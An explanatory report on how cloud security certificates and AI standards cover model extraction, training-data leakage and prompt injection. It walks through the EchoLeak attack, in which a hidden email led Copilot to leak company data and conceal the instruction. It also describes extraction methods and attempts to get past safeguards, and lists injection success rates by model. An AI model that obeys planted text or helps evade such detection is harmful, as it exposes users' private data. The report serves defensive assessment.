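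The accused companies' side is much less well documented. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called a similar White House accusation "pure slander". Fortune (2026) covered Anthropic's February accusations as part of a dispute over what counts as fraud and what is standard industry practice.

Anthropic's counts come from its own records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. It also cites the campaigns as a reason for controls on chip exports. Three US security agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations in a joint advisory in September. At least one of the advisory's dates is wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. Large-scale copying almost certainly took place, since several developers describe the same methods. The exact counts and how much the copying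 contributed to the Chinese models are less certain.

### What a rate limit can do

Suppose a competitor wants a million answers from a company's model. Each prompt has 500 tokens and each answer 2,000. The provider charges $3 per million tokens for prompts and $15 per million for answers, and allows each account 1,000 requests a day. (These prices and limits are made up.)

The prompts contain 500 million tokens and cost $1,500. The answers contain 2 billion tokens and cost $30,000, for a total of $31,500. The job would take 1,000 days with one account, or ten days with 100 accounts.

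To make the job last a year, the provider would have to limit each of the 100 accounts to about 27 requests a day. If the competitor had 3,500 accounts, the limit would have to be less than one request a day per account. Honest customers could not work under either limit, since a programmer's coding assistant can send hundreds of requests a day.

The real campaigns were spread just as thinly. Alibaba's peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Some accounts may have been much busier, but a limit of 1,000 a day would have done little to stop either campaign. Rate limits are still useful because they force an imitator to open more accounts, which gives the provider more chances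 to notice a connection between them.

### Account checks and restricted answers

Anthropic requires some users to prove their identity if it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and bans those who fail. This is less of a burden than checking everyone, but it can miss abuse through stolen keys. Proxy services, which resell access to customers the provider would refuse, also use keys stolen from legitimate companies. These companies can pass an identity check, and they may be blocked for someone else's traffic.

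The provider may also know who the customer is and still sell to it. OpenAI and Google confirmed that they serve Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which is legal, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese report that cites the Financial Times. Anthropic refuses to sell to such subsidiaries. An assessor can check that a provider follows its own customer rules, but two providers with very different rules could both pass.

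Restricting the answers makes them less useful for training. For example, Claude now summarises its reasoning, and Anthropic stops new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation in ways that could expose the full reasoning. This also means honest developers see less of how the model reached a wrong answer.

NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that providers subtly alter the answers they give to users suspected of copying a model. This could harm honest customers more than a block would, because a customer flagged by mistake would pay for worse answers without knowing it. Buyers should ask whether the provider does this, how often it flags the wrong account, and whether customers can appeal. If a SOC 2 report covers processing integrity, they can also ask whether the auditor examined the practice.

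Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences against imitation attacks in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks*. Three of the defences alter a model's answers to make them worse training material. One of these, ADS, weakened the copy made by one attack but had little effect on the copies made by two others. Another, Trace Rewriting, had a more consistent but modest effect.

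Three other defences hide a watermark in the answers so that the owner can later recognise a model trained on them. The watermark often did not appear in the copy. Where it did, an attacker could weaken it by rewriting the answers before training, though this also made the copy worse. With one of the watermarks, translating the answers into French and back reduced the copy's accuracy from 58% to 49%. A watermark may therefore help in a dispute over copying, but its absence does not prove that no copying took place.

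These experiments mostly used 1,000 queries and targeted open models with 70 or 72 billion parameters. They provide little evidence of how well the defences would work against a campaign of millions of exchanges.

### Monitoring for patterns

Since single queries look harmless, a provider has to examine them in groups. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, convert each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compare a group of 1,500 new queries with groups of past queries from honest users, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

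difference = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

If both groups contain the same mix of topics and wording, the difference between them is close to zero. The detector raises an alarm if the difference is larger than 95% of the differences between groups of honest queries. The provider can set this threshold without examples of attacks.

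The detector caught every group made up entirely of attack queries and wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest groups. It caught 59% of groups in which only 5% of the queries came from an attacker. Such mixing is a realistic tactic, since Anthropic found one proxy network that combined distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests across more than 20,000 accounts.

Even a low false-alarm rate can affect many honest users. If a platform checks 100,000 groups and 100 of them are pure attacks, the detector would flag all 100 attacks and about 300 honest groups. Three out of four alarms would be false, so a person should review them before the provider bans any accounts.

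The same method did worse when Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested it on different attacks. It recognised queries that attackers generated from templates, but it could hardly tell honest traffic from attack queries taken from ordinary public datasets. An assessor should therefore test a provider's monitoring with natural-looking queries spread over several accounts, and report the share of attacks it caught and the share of honest users it flagged.

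Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy, because the provider must keep some record of what they ask. If a buyer negotiates a contract under which the provider keeps no data, copying becomes harder to detect. An imitator can also spread its queries over several platforms so that no provider sees them all, which is why the three US agencies want providers to share what they find. A certificate for one platform cannot show whether that sharing works.

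### Recovering training data from answers

Language models can memorise passages of their training data and repeat them. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) credits Carlini and colleagues with first showing this, by recovering exact training text that included personal information. In 2023, another group extracted training text from ChatGPT.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter book. The cost excludes the initial attempts to get past safeguards, which two of the models required.

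| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of recovering the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and the researchers mainly chose books that another model was known to have memorised. They also used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models by risk. All four models are now old, but the Claude run took only 738 queries, including the attempts to get past its safeguards. One account could have sent them all in a day under the 1,000-request limit in the earlier example.

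Text that appears often in the training data is much easier to recover. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To* (2026) tested whether two open models, given the start of a training passage, would continue it exactly. They did so in under 1% of attempts when the passage appeared once in the training data, and in 45% to 49% when it appeared at least ten times, though only 26 passages were that common. Removing duplicates is therefore a sensible control. But companies often train on a small fine-tuning dataset several times, so the drug company should not assume that the 1% figure applies to its secrets.

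Fine-tuning can also undo a provider's protections. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) fine-tuned three commercial models to expand plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led models to reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) notes that researchers had already used fine-tuning to extract parts of New York Times articles from ChatGPT. If a platform sells fine-tuning, an assessor should test for leaks both before and after it.

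Redacting a dataset before publishing it may not protect the removed details either. Diffusion language models can fill gaps in the middle of a text, and the study of these models found they can restore sensitive details they have memorised. A hospital that trains such a model on full records and publishes redacted versions of them could expose its patients.

An attacker may only need to learn whether a record was in the training data, an attack called membership inference. If a hospital trains a model only on records of patients with one disease, proof that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

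A test for either kind of leak needs a comparison, because a model can sometimes predict text it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends comparing training text with similar text left out of training. The drug company could write 200 fictional research records, add a random half to its fine-tuning data, and then try to recover all 200. If the model completes 30 of the records it was trained on and none of the others, it is leaking. If it completes about as many from each half, the records were probably predictable.

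### Grading the three losses

The grades below apply to ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and FedRAMP.

| Loss | Grade | Evidence that would justify a better grade |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weight files | Not seen | An assessor's tests of access to the stores that hold the weights |
| Imitation through answers, including recovery of parameters | Absent | Trial copying from several accounts, with detection and false-alarm rates |
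| Recovery of training data, including membership inference | Absent | Trial recovery from the finished model, with a comparison group |

The buyer can often raise the rating for theft of weight files to "tested". A SOC 2 Type 2 report or a FedRAMP Security Decision Record may show that an assessor tested access to where the weights are stored. For ISO/IEC 27001, the buyer would need the Statement of Applicability and some record of the auditor's tests.

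Model imitation fits poorly into general certification schemes. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that distillation attacks do not threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of AI services, and that the risk falls mainly on model developers. An auditor who works from those three categories may have no reason to check for copying. Recovering training data does breach confidentiality, but a company can pass a general audit of its data stores without anyone trying to extract the data from the model.

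If a FedRAMP provider documents its monitoring for distillation as a way of meeting one of the logging indicators, the buyer can count the assessor's check of that monitoring as evidence about the provider. FedRAMP would still be graded "absent". C5:2026 stays "not seen", as it did for poisoning. An AIC4 report would raise the grade for recovery of training data to "required", under BSI's guidance on criterion SR-02.

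## Checking for cover against prompt injection

A prompt injection can take a single email from someone without an account on the platform, while copying a model usually takes thousands of questions sent from accounts there.

In a direct injection, the attacker types the hostile text into the application. For example, a claimant might use an insurer's chat window to tell the claims assistant to ignore its payment rules. If the claimant hides the same instruction in a repair estimate, the injection is indirect, and the person using the assistant may be an honest employee.

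Both kinds differ from a jailbreak, in which a user tries to make a model do something its developer forbids, such as give dangerous advice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on jailbreaks and prompt injection under separate headings. Buyers should not treat a good result for one as evidence about the other.

### Why a model cannot separate instructions from data

AWS compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on databases. The comparison is fair about who has to guard against the attack, but it suggests a fix that does not exist. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous for that reason in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025.

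Suppose a website asks for a policy number and pastes the customer's entry into a command for its database. An attacker can enter part of a command instead of a number, and the database will run it. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the developer gives the database a fixed command with an empty slot and passes the customer's entry separately to fill it. The database then treats the entry only as a value to look up. If someone enters a command, the database searches for a policy with that text as its number and finds nothing.

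A language model has no separate slot for data. The application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any email being processed into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts each new token from everything before it. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to ignore instructions between them. But the markers are tokens too, and no other software enforces the separation, so it depends on the model's training. David C therefore thinks that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. This argument applies to current models and might not hold for a different design.

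Markers and training make attacks harder. David C is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks con artists use on people. Such a message may look like ordinary business correspondence and contain no phrase that a filter would recognise.

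### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's documents and messages. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this information by sending an employee one email. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack worked if the employee later asked Copilot a question during ordinary work. The data Copilot could access included emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and SharePoint documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

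*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) matches each step of the attack to controls in the NIST catalogue that FedRAMP uses.

| Step | Safeguard | Why the attack got past it | Related general controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | A filter for hostile instructions | The text looked like normal business mail | Information Input Validation, Spam Protection |
| Copilot gathers material for an answer | Access permissions | Copilot could read both the outside email and the employee's internal files | Least Privilege |
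| Copilot writes the answer | Removal of outside links | The filter missed one type of link | Information Flow Enforcement, Boundary Protection |
| The application displays the answer | A list of approved web addresses | An approved Microsoft service passed the request on to an outside address | Information Flow Enforcement, Boundary Protection |

A stricter list of approved addresses would have stopped the automatic leak, even though the model had already followed the attacker's instructions. The employee could still have leaked the data by clicking the link.

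Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. The public advisory followed on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, or critical. The vulnerability database GCVE labels it a flaw in a purely hosted service, so customers had nothing to install.

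Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft now strips the relevant links and embedded images from incoming messages and has reportedly added options to keep outside messages from Copilot in some situations. These changes block the route the researchers found, but the model still processes instructions and data together.

Vulnerability records list the affected product but not its certificates. To find out whether a Microsoft certificate or report for January to May 2025 covered Copilot, a customer would have to look for the product by name in its scope. A clean SOC 2 report for those months would not contradict the discovery of the vulnerability, because the accountant may never have sent Copilot a hostile email. The FedRAMP controls in the table have the same weakness. Reddy and Gujral matched them to the attack after it was known, and nothing in titles such as "Least Privilege" requires an assessor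 to try such an attack.

### What general controls can limit

Under least privilege, an assistant gets only the access its task requires. If the insurer's assistant can open only the claim it is working on, a hostile email cannot expose other customers' files, though it can still affect how the assistant handles that claim. If the insurer also limits each payment to $200, an attacker who succeeds with 100 emails can still collect $20,000, so the insurer needs a limit on the daily total as well.

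Limits on outbound traffic can keep stolen data inside the network. EchoLeak shows that data can still get out through an approved destination if that service forwards requests. To check for this, an assessor could put a harmless marker in a test file and try to send it out through each approved service.

The software developer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". Leung and colleagues use the term to describe systems that are exploitable because of how their owners built them. Removing any one of the three prevents an attacker from using the model to send out private data. The insurer's assistant needs customer files and incoming emails to do its job, so outside communication is the obvious one of the three to restrict. That restriction would not prevent a fraudulent payment, because the attacker needs only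 a hostile email and the payment tool.

Requiring a person to approve payments helps if that person looks at the original documents. An approver who sees only the assistant's summary may be reading text that the attacker has influenced. Staff who approve hundreds of small payments a day will probably stop checking them carefully, so it makes sense to require approval only for large or unusual ones.

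David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, which could mean recording the model's full inputs and outputs and its use of tools. Attackers usually have to refine their methods, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attacker early. But logs mainly help after an attack. With EchoLeak, the data would have left as soon as the answer appeared on the employee's screen. The hostile email also contained an instruction to Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have had little reason to ask anyone to check the logs. Logs are also often too long for a person to read through.

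These controls cover different parts of a system, and one may not help against an attack on another part. Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to a different layer. For example, a filter on incoming messages would not catch hostile text already in the agent's long-term memory. This limit would matter less for attacks like EchoLeak, which had to pass through several layers and could have been stopped at any of them.

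### Restricting a model after it reads untrusted text

A stronger approach is to assume that the injection will work and use ordinary software to limit what the model can do next. David C quotes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. A stranger who emails the insurer has no right to approve payments, so an assistant that has read the stranger's email should not be able to approve them either, whatever the email says.

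The insurer bought the assistant to read claims and pay the small ones. The rule would make it much less useful for this, because a member of staff would have to approve every payment that followed from an email. Other designs preserve more of the assistant's usefulness.

One defence is to fix the plan in advance. The model plans its steps from the staff member's request alone, and the software blocks any others. If the request is to summarise new emails about a claim, the plan contains no payment, and a hostile email cannot add one. But the assistant cannot act on anything useful it learns along the way. If an email says the claimant has moved, the assistant cannot send the forms to the new address until someone makes a new request.

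Another defence is to separate reading from acting. One model reads the email but has no tools and can return only certain values, such as a claim number, a date and an amount. Ordinary code checks these values against the policy before a separate component makes the payment. An attacker can't pass an instruction through a date field but can still submit a false amount, so the insurer still needs its usual fraud checks. The assistant also loses any information that doesn't fit the form, such as a claimant's explanation of why the claim is late.

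Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping outside content apart from internal documents, and acknowledge that Copilot might then ignore relevant information. They also suggest putting tags around outside text and telling the model not to follow instructions inside them. Graders should not count tags as the same kind of restriction as separation, because the model can still follow the tagged instructions.

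Any restriction has to apply whenever the agent uses untrusted text, even if it saved that text in an earlier session. Chu describes how a hostile document could corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. If the claims assistant saves a note from an email and reads it the following month, the assistant's privileges should drop again.

An assessor can check these designs without fooling the model. They can send the forbidden payment command directly, as if an injection had succeeded, and see whether the software blocks it.

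### Measured success rates in late 2026

The table shows attack success rates converted from published robustness scores. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the German IT consultancy ctsd, gives the figures for GPT-6 Astra and the first one for Claude Opus 5. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives those for GPT-6 Sol, whose release OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The technology news site The Decoder reports the rest, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

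| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Direct injection | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injection through outside content, such as documents | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct injection | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection, as compared with GPT-6 Astra | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
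| Claude Mythos 5 | The same Gray Swan test | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same Gray Swan test | 2.8% |

Direct injection almost never worked against the two OpenAI models, but indirect injection worked hundreds of times as often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a gap in the same direction for an earlier model. An advertisement that quotes only the 99.99% figure for direct attacks is therefore little help to the insurer, which is mainly worried about indirect injection through hostile emails.

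Claude Opus 5 has three rates in the table, and a provider could truthfully quote any of them. The zero rate is for a browser agent with Anthropic's software around it, and the test's 129 scenarios are too few to distinguish a true rate of zero from one or two percent. The 2.0% comes from a test that allowed repeated attempts. Neither rate measures how the model would perform with the insurer's payment tool.

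The number of attempts can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reported tests of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in which all 200 injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models have replaced Opus 4.6, so these are not current rates, but they show that a figure for one setting and one attempt can mislead.

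Buyers also have to check that the configuration tested matches the one they use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards. For any quoted attack success rate, the insurer should ask exactly which model and safeguards were tested, how the attack reached the model, which tools the model had and how many attempts were made.

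### Whether anyone can certify the remaining risk

David C says prompt injection will remain a residual risk and advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" it. If a system cannot tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has also acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. On this view, a certificate that declares a platform secure against prompt injection would be false even if the assessor did the work well.

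But certificates do not normally guarantee that no attack will succeed, and governments openly accept some risk when they authorize a system. A certificate could therefore state a measured attack success rate, which would inform buyers. In Gray Swan's test, the rate fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, which is a good reason to prefer the newer model.

The difficulty is in turning a rate into a limit on losses. Suppose an attacker sends the insurer 100 hostile emails and each has a 2.87% chance of success, the rate for GPT-6 Sol. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

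1 − (1 − 0.0287)^100 ≈ 95%.

Real attempts are not independent. If they were, a 17.8% success rate per attempt against Opus 4.6 would give an attacker about a 98% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. The measured rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. The insurer cannot assume that its setup is one of the hard ones, and an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it.

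With a limit of $200 per payment, the 100 emails would produce an expected loss of about $574. If the software also limits payments to $1,000 a day, the insurer cannot lose more than that in a day, even if the true success rate is ten times higher. The loss from a leaked medical file has no similar limit. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average, and for a loss of that size even a 1% success rate may be too high.

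A measured rate can also leave out whole types of attack. Chu's survey of 116 papers, which runs to April 2026, found no benchmark that tests attacks persisting from one session to another. Losses may also be linked, because an attack that works on one company's assistant may work on others built on the same model. Leung and colleagues warn that failures of widely used models could lead many insured companies to claim at once. For systems with the lethal trifecta, they recommend "controls before coverage", meaning owners should fix the design before turning to insurance.

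A more defensible certificate would therefore cover the restrictions and report the success rate separately. An assessor can establish that software blocks certain actions after a model has read untrusted text. The assessor can also report the success rate for a named model, with named safeguards, in a particular test on a particular date. The insurer can rely on the first finding to limit its losses and use the second to compare models.

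### The grade for prompt injection

ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and FedRAMP should be graded "absent" for both direct and indirect injection. None requires a safeguard against hostile instructions in text, and a provider could pass all three without anyone attempting an injection attack. The grade for C5:2026 remains "not seen". An AIC4 report justifies a grade of "required" only if, under the criteria or BSI's guidance, the duty to address AI-specific attacks covers prompt injection.

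General controls should count towards other rows of the buyer's table. For example, if an assessor tried and failed to exceed the assistant's permissions, the buyer can record that as evidence in the row for misuse of connected tools. The provider's report will not cover permissions that the insurer sets itself, so the insurer should test its own payment limits, approved destinations and approval steps before connecting the assistant to real emails.

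## Applying AI security requirements from governments and standards bodies

Governments and standards bodies have written security requirements for AI, and some cover threats that general cloud certificates leave out. Few of these requirements lead to a certificate, but a buyer can still use them as a checklist or write them into a contract. The buyer needs to know which provisions are mandatory and whether anyone independent checks compliance.

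### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI, one of the European Union's three official standards organisations, adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, in December 2025. It covers AI systems that organisations intend to deploy, including generative AI. The British technology trade association techUK reports in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that the standard builds on a UK government code of practice and on guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies.

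The standard has 13 principles, divided into 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 contain a requirement (marked by "shall" in ETSI's documents) and 23 contain only recommendations (marked by "should").

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | With a "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 26 | 18 |
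| Secure development | 5. Track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 31 | 22 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 5 | 4 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates and patches; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 8 | 3 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 2 |

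Maintenance has the smallest share of mandatory requirements in ETSI's standard. For example, ETSI requires an organisation that runs an AI system to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends analysing the logs. An organisation could therefore meet every mandatory monitoring requirement without anyone reading its logs.

ETSI divides security duties among Developers, who create or adapt a model or system; System Operators, who deploy and maintain it; and Data Custodians, who control data permissions and integrity. It also defines End-users and "affected entities", but gives them almost no duties. One organisation can have several roles. If the insurer calls a hosted model for its claims assistant, it is a System Operator and probably also the Data Custodian for its claims files. If it fine-tunes the model, it becomes a Developer too. A provider that claims to follow EN 304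 223 should therefore say which roles the claim covers.

Some of the duties give a buyer useful information. Developers must tell System Operators about threats they cannot resolve, so the insurer can ask for that notice in writing. Developers and System Operators must also rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so the insurer could not rely on a published attack success rate alone.

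The rules on suppliers in EN 304 223 are weaker. A company must investigate an external provider before working with it, but ETSI only recommends making sure that the provider follows the standard. The insurer could therefore comply with the standard while using a platform that does not.

### What EN 304 223 requires for each threat

The table gives the main provisions on the three threats, with their numbers so that a buyer can quote them in a contract.

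| Threat | Requirements ("shall") | Recommendations ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Check and sanitise data and inputs (5.2.1-4.1); document where public training data came from and how the model uses it (5.2.4-2) | Cover poisoning in threat modelling (5.1.3-1); record the web address and time of each download (5.2.4-2.1); analyse logs for unexpected behaviour (5.4.2-2) |
| Extraction | Apply controls against attacks through an interface offered to customers (5.2.2-2); protect confidential weights and training data in proportion (5.2.1-4.2) | Cover membership inference and similar attacks in threat modelling (5.1.3-1); check that outputs do not let users reverse-engineer the model or its training data (5.2.5-4) |
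| Prompt injection | Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks (5.1.2-2); give it only the permissions it needs on other systems (5.1.2-6) | Check that outputs do not give users unintended influence over the system (5.2.5-4.1) |

ETSI accepts that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Good records then let them check whether a reported page was in the training set, but ETSI only recommends recording the details they would need, the page's address and the time of download. A developer that wrote "public web pages, collected in 2025" could argue that it had met the requirement and still be unable to find the page. The duty to sanitise data addresses poisoning more directly, because ETSI defines sanitisation to include removing malicious content. That duty justifies a grade of "required", although no filter reliably catches every poisoned document.

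Model extraction is also rated "required". ETSI's example of a suitable control is a limit on how fast customers can query the model. A provider could apply only that limit, which would barely slow an imitator with thousands of accounts. A buyer worried about copying should also require monitoring across accounts in the contract.

Prompt injection is harder to grade because the term appears in none of the 72 provisions. The introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks of AI, which alone would justify only a grade of "mentioned". However, ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, and a hostile email to the claims assistant fits that definition. Provision 5.1.2-2 therefore creates a duty that covers prompt injection, so "required" is a fair grade.

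An assessor would have trouble enforcing that duty. No current developer can promise that a language model will withstand every prompt injection, and ETSI does not give an attack success rate above which a system fails, so two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The provision on permissions is much easier to check, because an assessor can compare what the assistant can do with what its job requires.

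According to provision 5.1.3-4 of the standard, a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after organisations apply controls. This is more cautious than ETSI's (2026) announcement of the standard, in which committee chair Scott Cadzow said that organisations can have "full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design.

### Who checks conformity with EN 304 223

ETSI's companion document to EN 304 223, TS 104 216, is supposed to explain how to assess a system against that standard. EN 304 223 already refers readers to it, but techUK described it in January 2026 as still in development. It is not among the four documents listed on ETSI's *TC SAI* committee page, though that list is only a selection. If a provider claims an assessment under TS 104 216, the buyer should ask for the edition number and publication date.

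Without a shared method, a claim to comply with EN 304 223 depends on the provider's judgement or on tests its assessor devised. Developers must test a system as part of a security assessment before they release it, but ETSI only recommends independent testers. None of the three threats can therefore be graded "tested".

In May 2026, ETSI published a related specification, TS 104 033, *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform*. It is for designers of the hardware and software that host AI applications. Under the specification, the platform has the role of a System Operator in EN 304 223.

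Its firm requirements mostly concern conventional security. The platform must keep models and datasets confidential in storage and in transit, and prevent customers from accessing each other's content. It must also be able to resume a training job after a fault or attack. The measures closest to model-specific threats are only recommendations: verifying a model's integrity before using it, detecting answers that could reveal sensitive data, and isolating prompts from other data to prevent injection.

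Buyers should ask how a platform keeps prompts separate from data. ETSI suggests using separate software processes or separate hardware channels, but this will not stop a prompt injection if the model then processes both as one sequence of tokens.

### NIST's control overlays

NIST is adapting controls that many organisations already use. It is writing overlays, which adjust its SP 800-53 catalogue for a particular kind of system. FedRAMP's Rev5 route is based on that catalogue, so finished overlays could affect what FedRAMP's assessors look for, but only if FedRAMP or an agency adopts them.

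NIST (2026) set out the method in January in an annotated outline for predictive AI. Its staff match the attacks in Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue to controls in SP 800-53. They also identify the controls that an organisation should already have, on the assumption that it meets NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems. They then tailor the selected controls to the AI system, including some that are already in the baseline. For each control, an overlay can:

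- recommend a value for something the control leaves open, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities
- change the wording of the requirement
- add to the "discussion", the explanatory text that comes with the requirement
- suggest related controls and further reading.

One example is SC-07(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", a control against the unauthorised removal of information from a system. The moderate baseline does not include it, but the overlay adds it for when a model is in use or under maintenance, and links it to extraction attacks in the catalogue.

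The requirement's wording is unchanged, but the new discussion covers how ordinary use of an application can leak information about a model and its training data. NIST suggests testing whether an attacker can feed in data that helps extract more of the training set. How often to run these tests may depend on how sensitive the data is and how important the system is.

Suppose the drug company trains a model to predict whether a compound is toxic. Under the original control, an assessor might only try to send a marked file out of the network. An assessor who follows the overlay would also query the model and check whether its answers reveal research records. But because the new text is in the discussion, an assessor who tested only file transfers could still argue that the company had met the requirement.

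The other ten sample controls have the same weakness. All 11 add discussion, but none changes the requirement. Only one also sets a value, for when to scan for vulnerabilities. NIST lists 48 more controls it may include and says the list is incomplete, so the final overlay could be stricter.

For a control on malicious code, NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as software identifies SQL injection. This may catch commands aimed at the software around a predictive model, but the passage would be a poor template for the later overlays. In an overlay for language models, it would encourage the comparison with SQL injection that David C calls dangerous.

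NIST plans five reports:

| Report | Subject | Latest version on the project page |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and methodology | Some content in the January 2026 outline |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Annotated outline, January 2026 |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | None |
| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers | None |
| IR 8605D | Using one or more AI agents | None |

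NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had only the outline and an August 2025 concept paper when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. A provider that advertises compliance with "NIST's AI overlays" is therefore claiming to meet requirements that NIST has not finished writing. The insurer needs the reports on generative AI and agents, and the page has no outline for either.

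Buyers should search for the project under two names. NIST called it COSAiS, for "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems", until 20 October 2026, when it changed the name to COSIS to follow an executive order of 29 September. The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST did not alter documents it had already issued, so the January outline still has the old name.

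### Germany's AIC4 and its planned successor

Auditors can already use the German BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021), which extends C5 to services that use machine learning.

KPMG, which helps companies prepare for AIC4 audits, says a provider must hold a valid C5 attestation to undergo one. BSI also calls C5 a prerequisite, but says AIC4 could in principle be combined with a comparable catalogue for cloud services. A buyer should normally expect two reports and check that they cover the same service and period.

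BSI designed AIC4 with boosting algorithms, random forests and deep neural networks in mind. The first two combine many simpler models. BSI says typical uses are sorting or marking up images and processing text or speech. AIC4 did not focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, or on federated learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data. BSI says the criteria need changes and additions for both.

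AIC4 would suit an insurer's model for recognising car damage in photographs, but it fits the claims assistant less well. Although a language model is a deep neural network that processes text, its developers usually train it partly by reinforcement learning. AIC4 is also older than current assistants that can make payments.

The robustness criteria could still help both providers and customers. A provider must analyse what could happen if its model is not robust and put safeguards in place. The audit report should then describe the kind of robustness the service has, the extent to which the provider ensures it and its limits. If a report on a language model does not discuss prompt injection among those limits, the buyer can ask about it.

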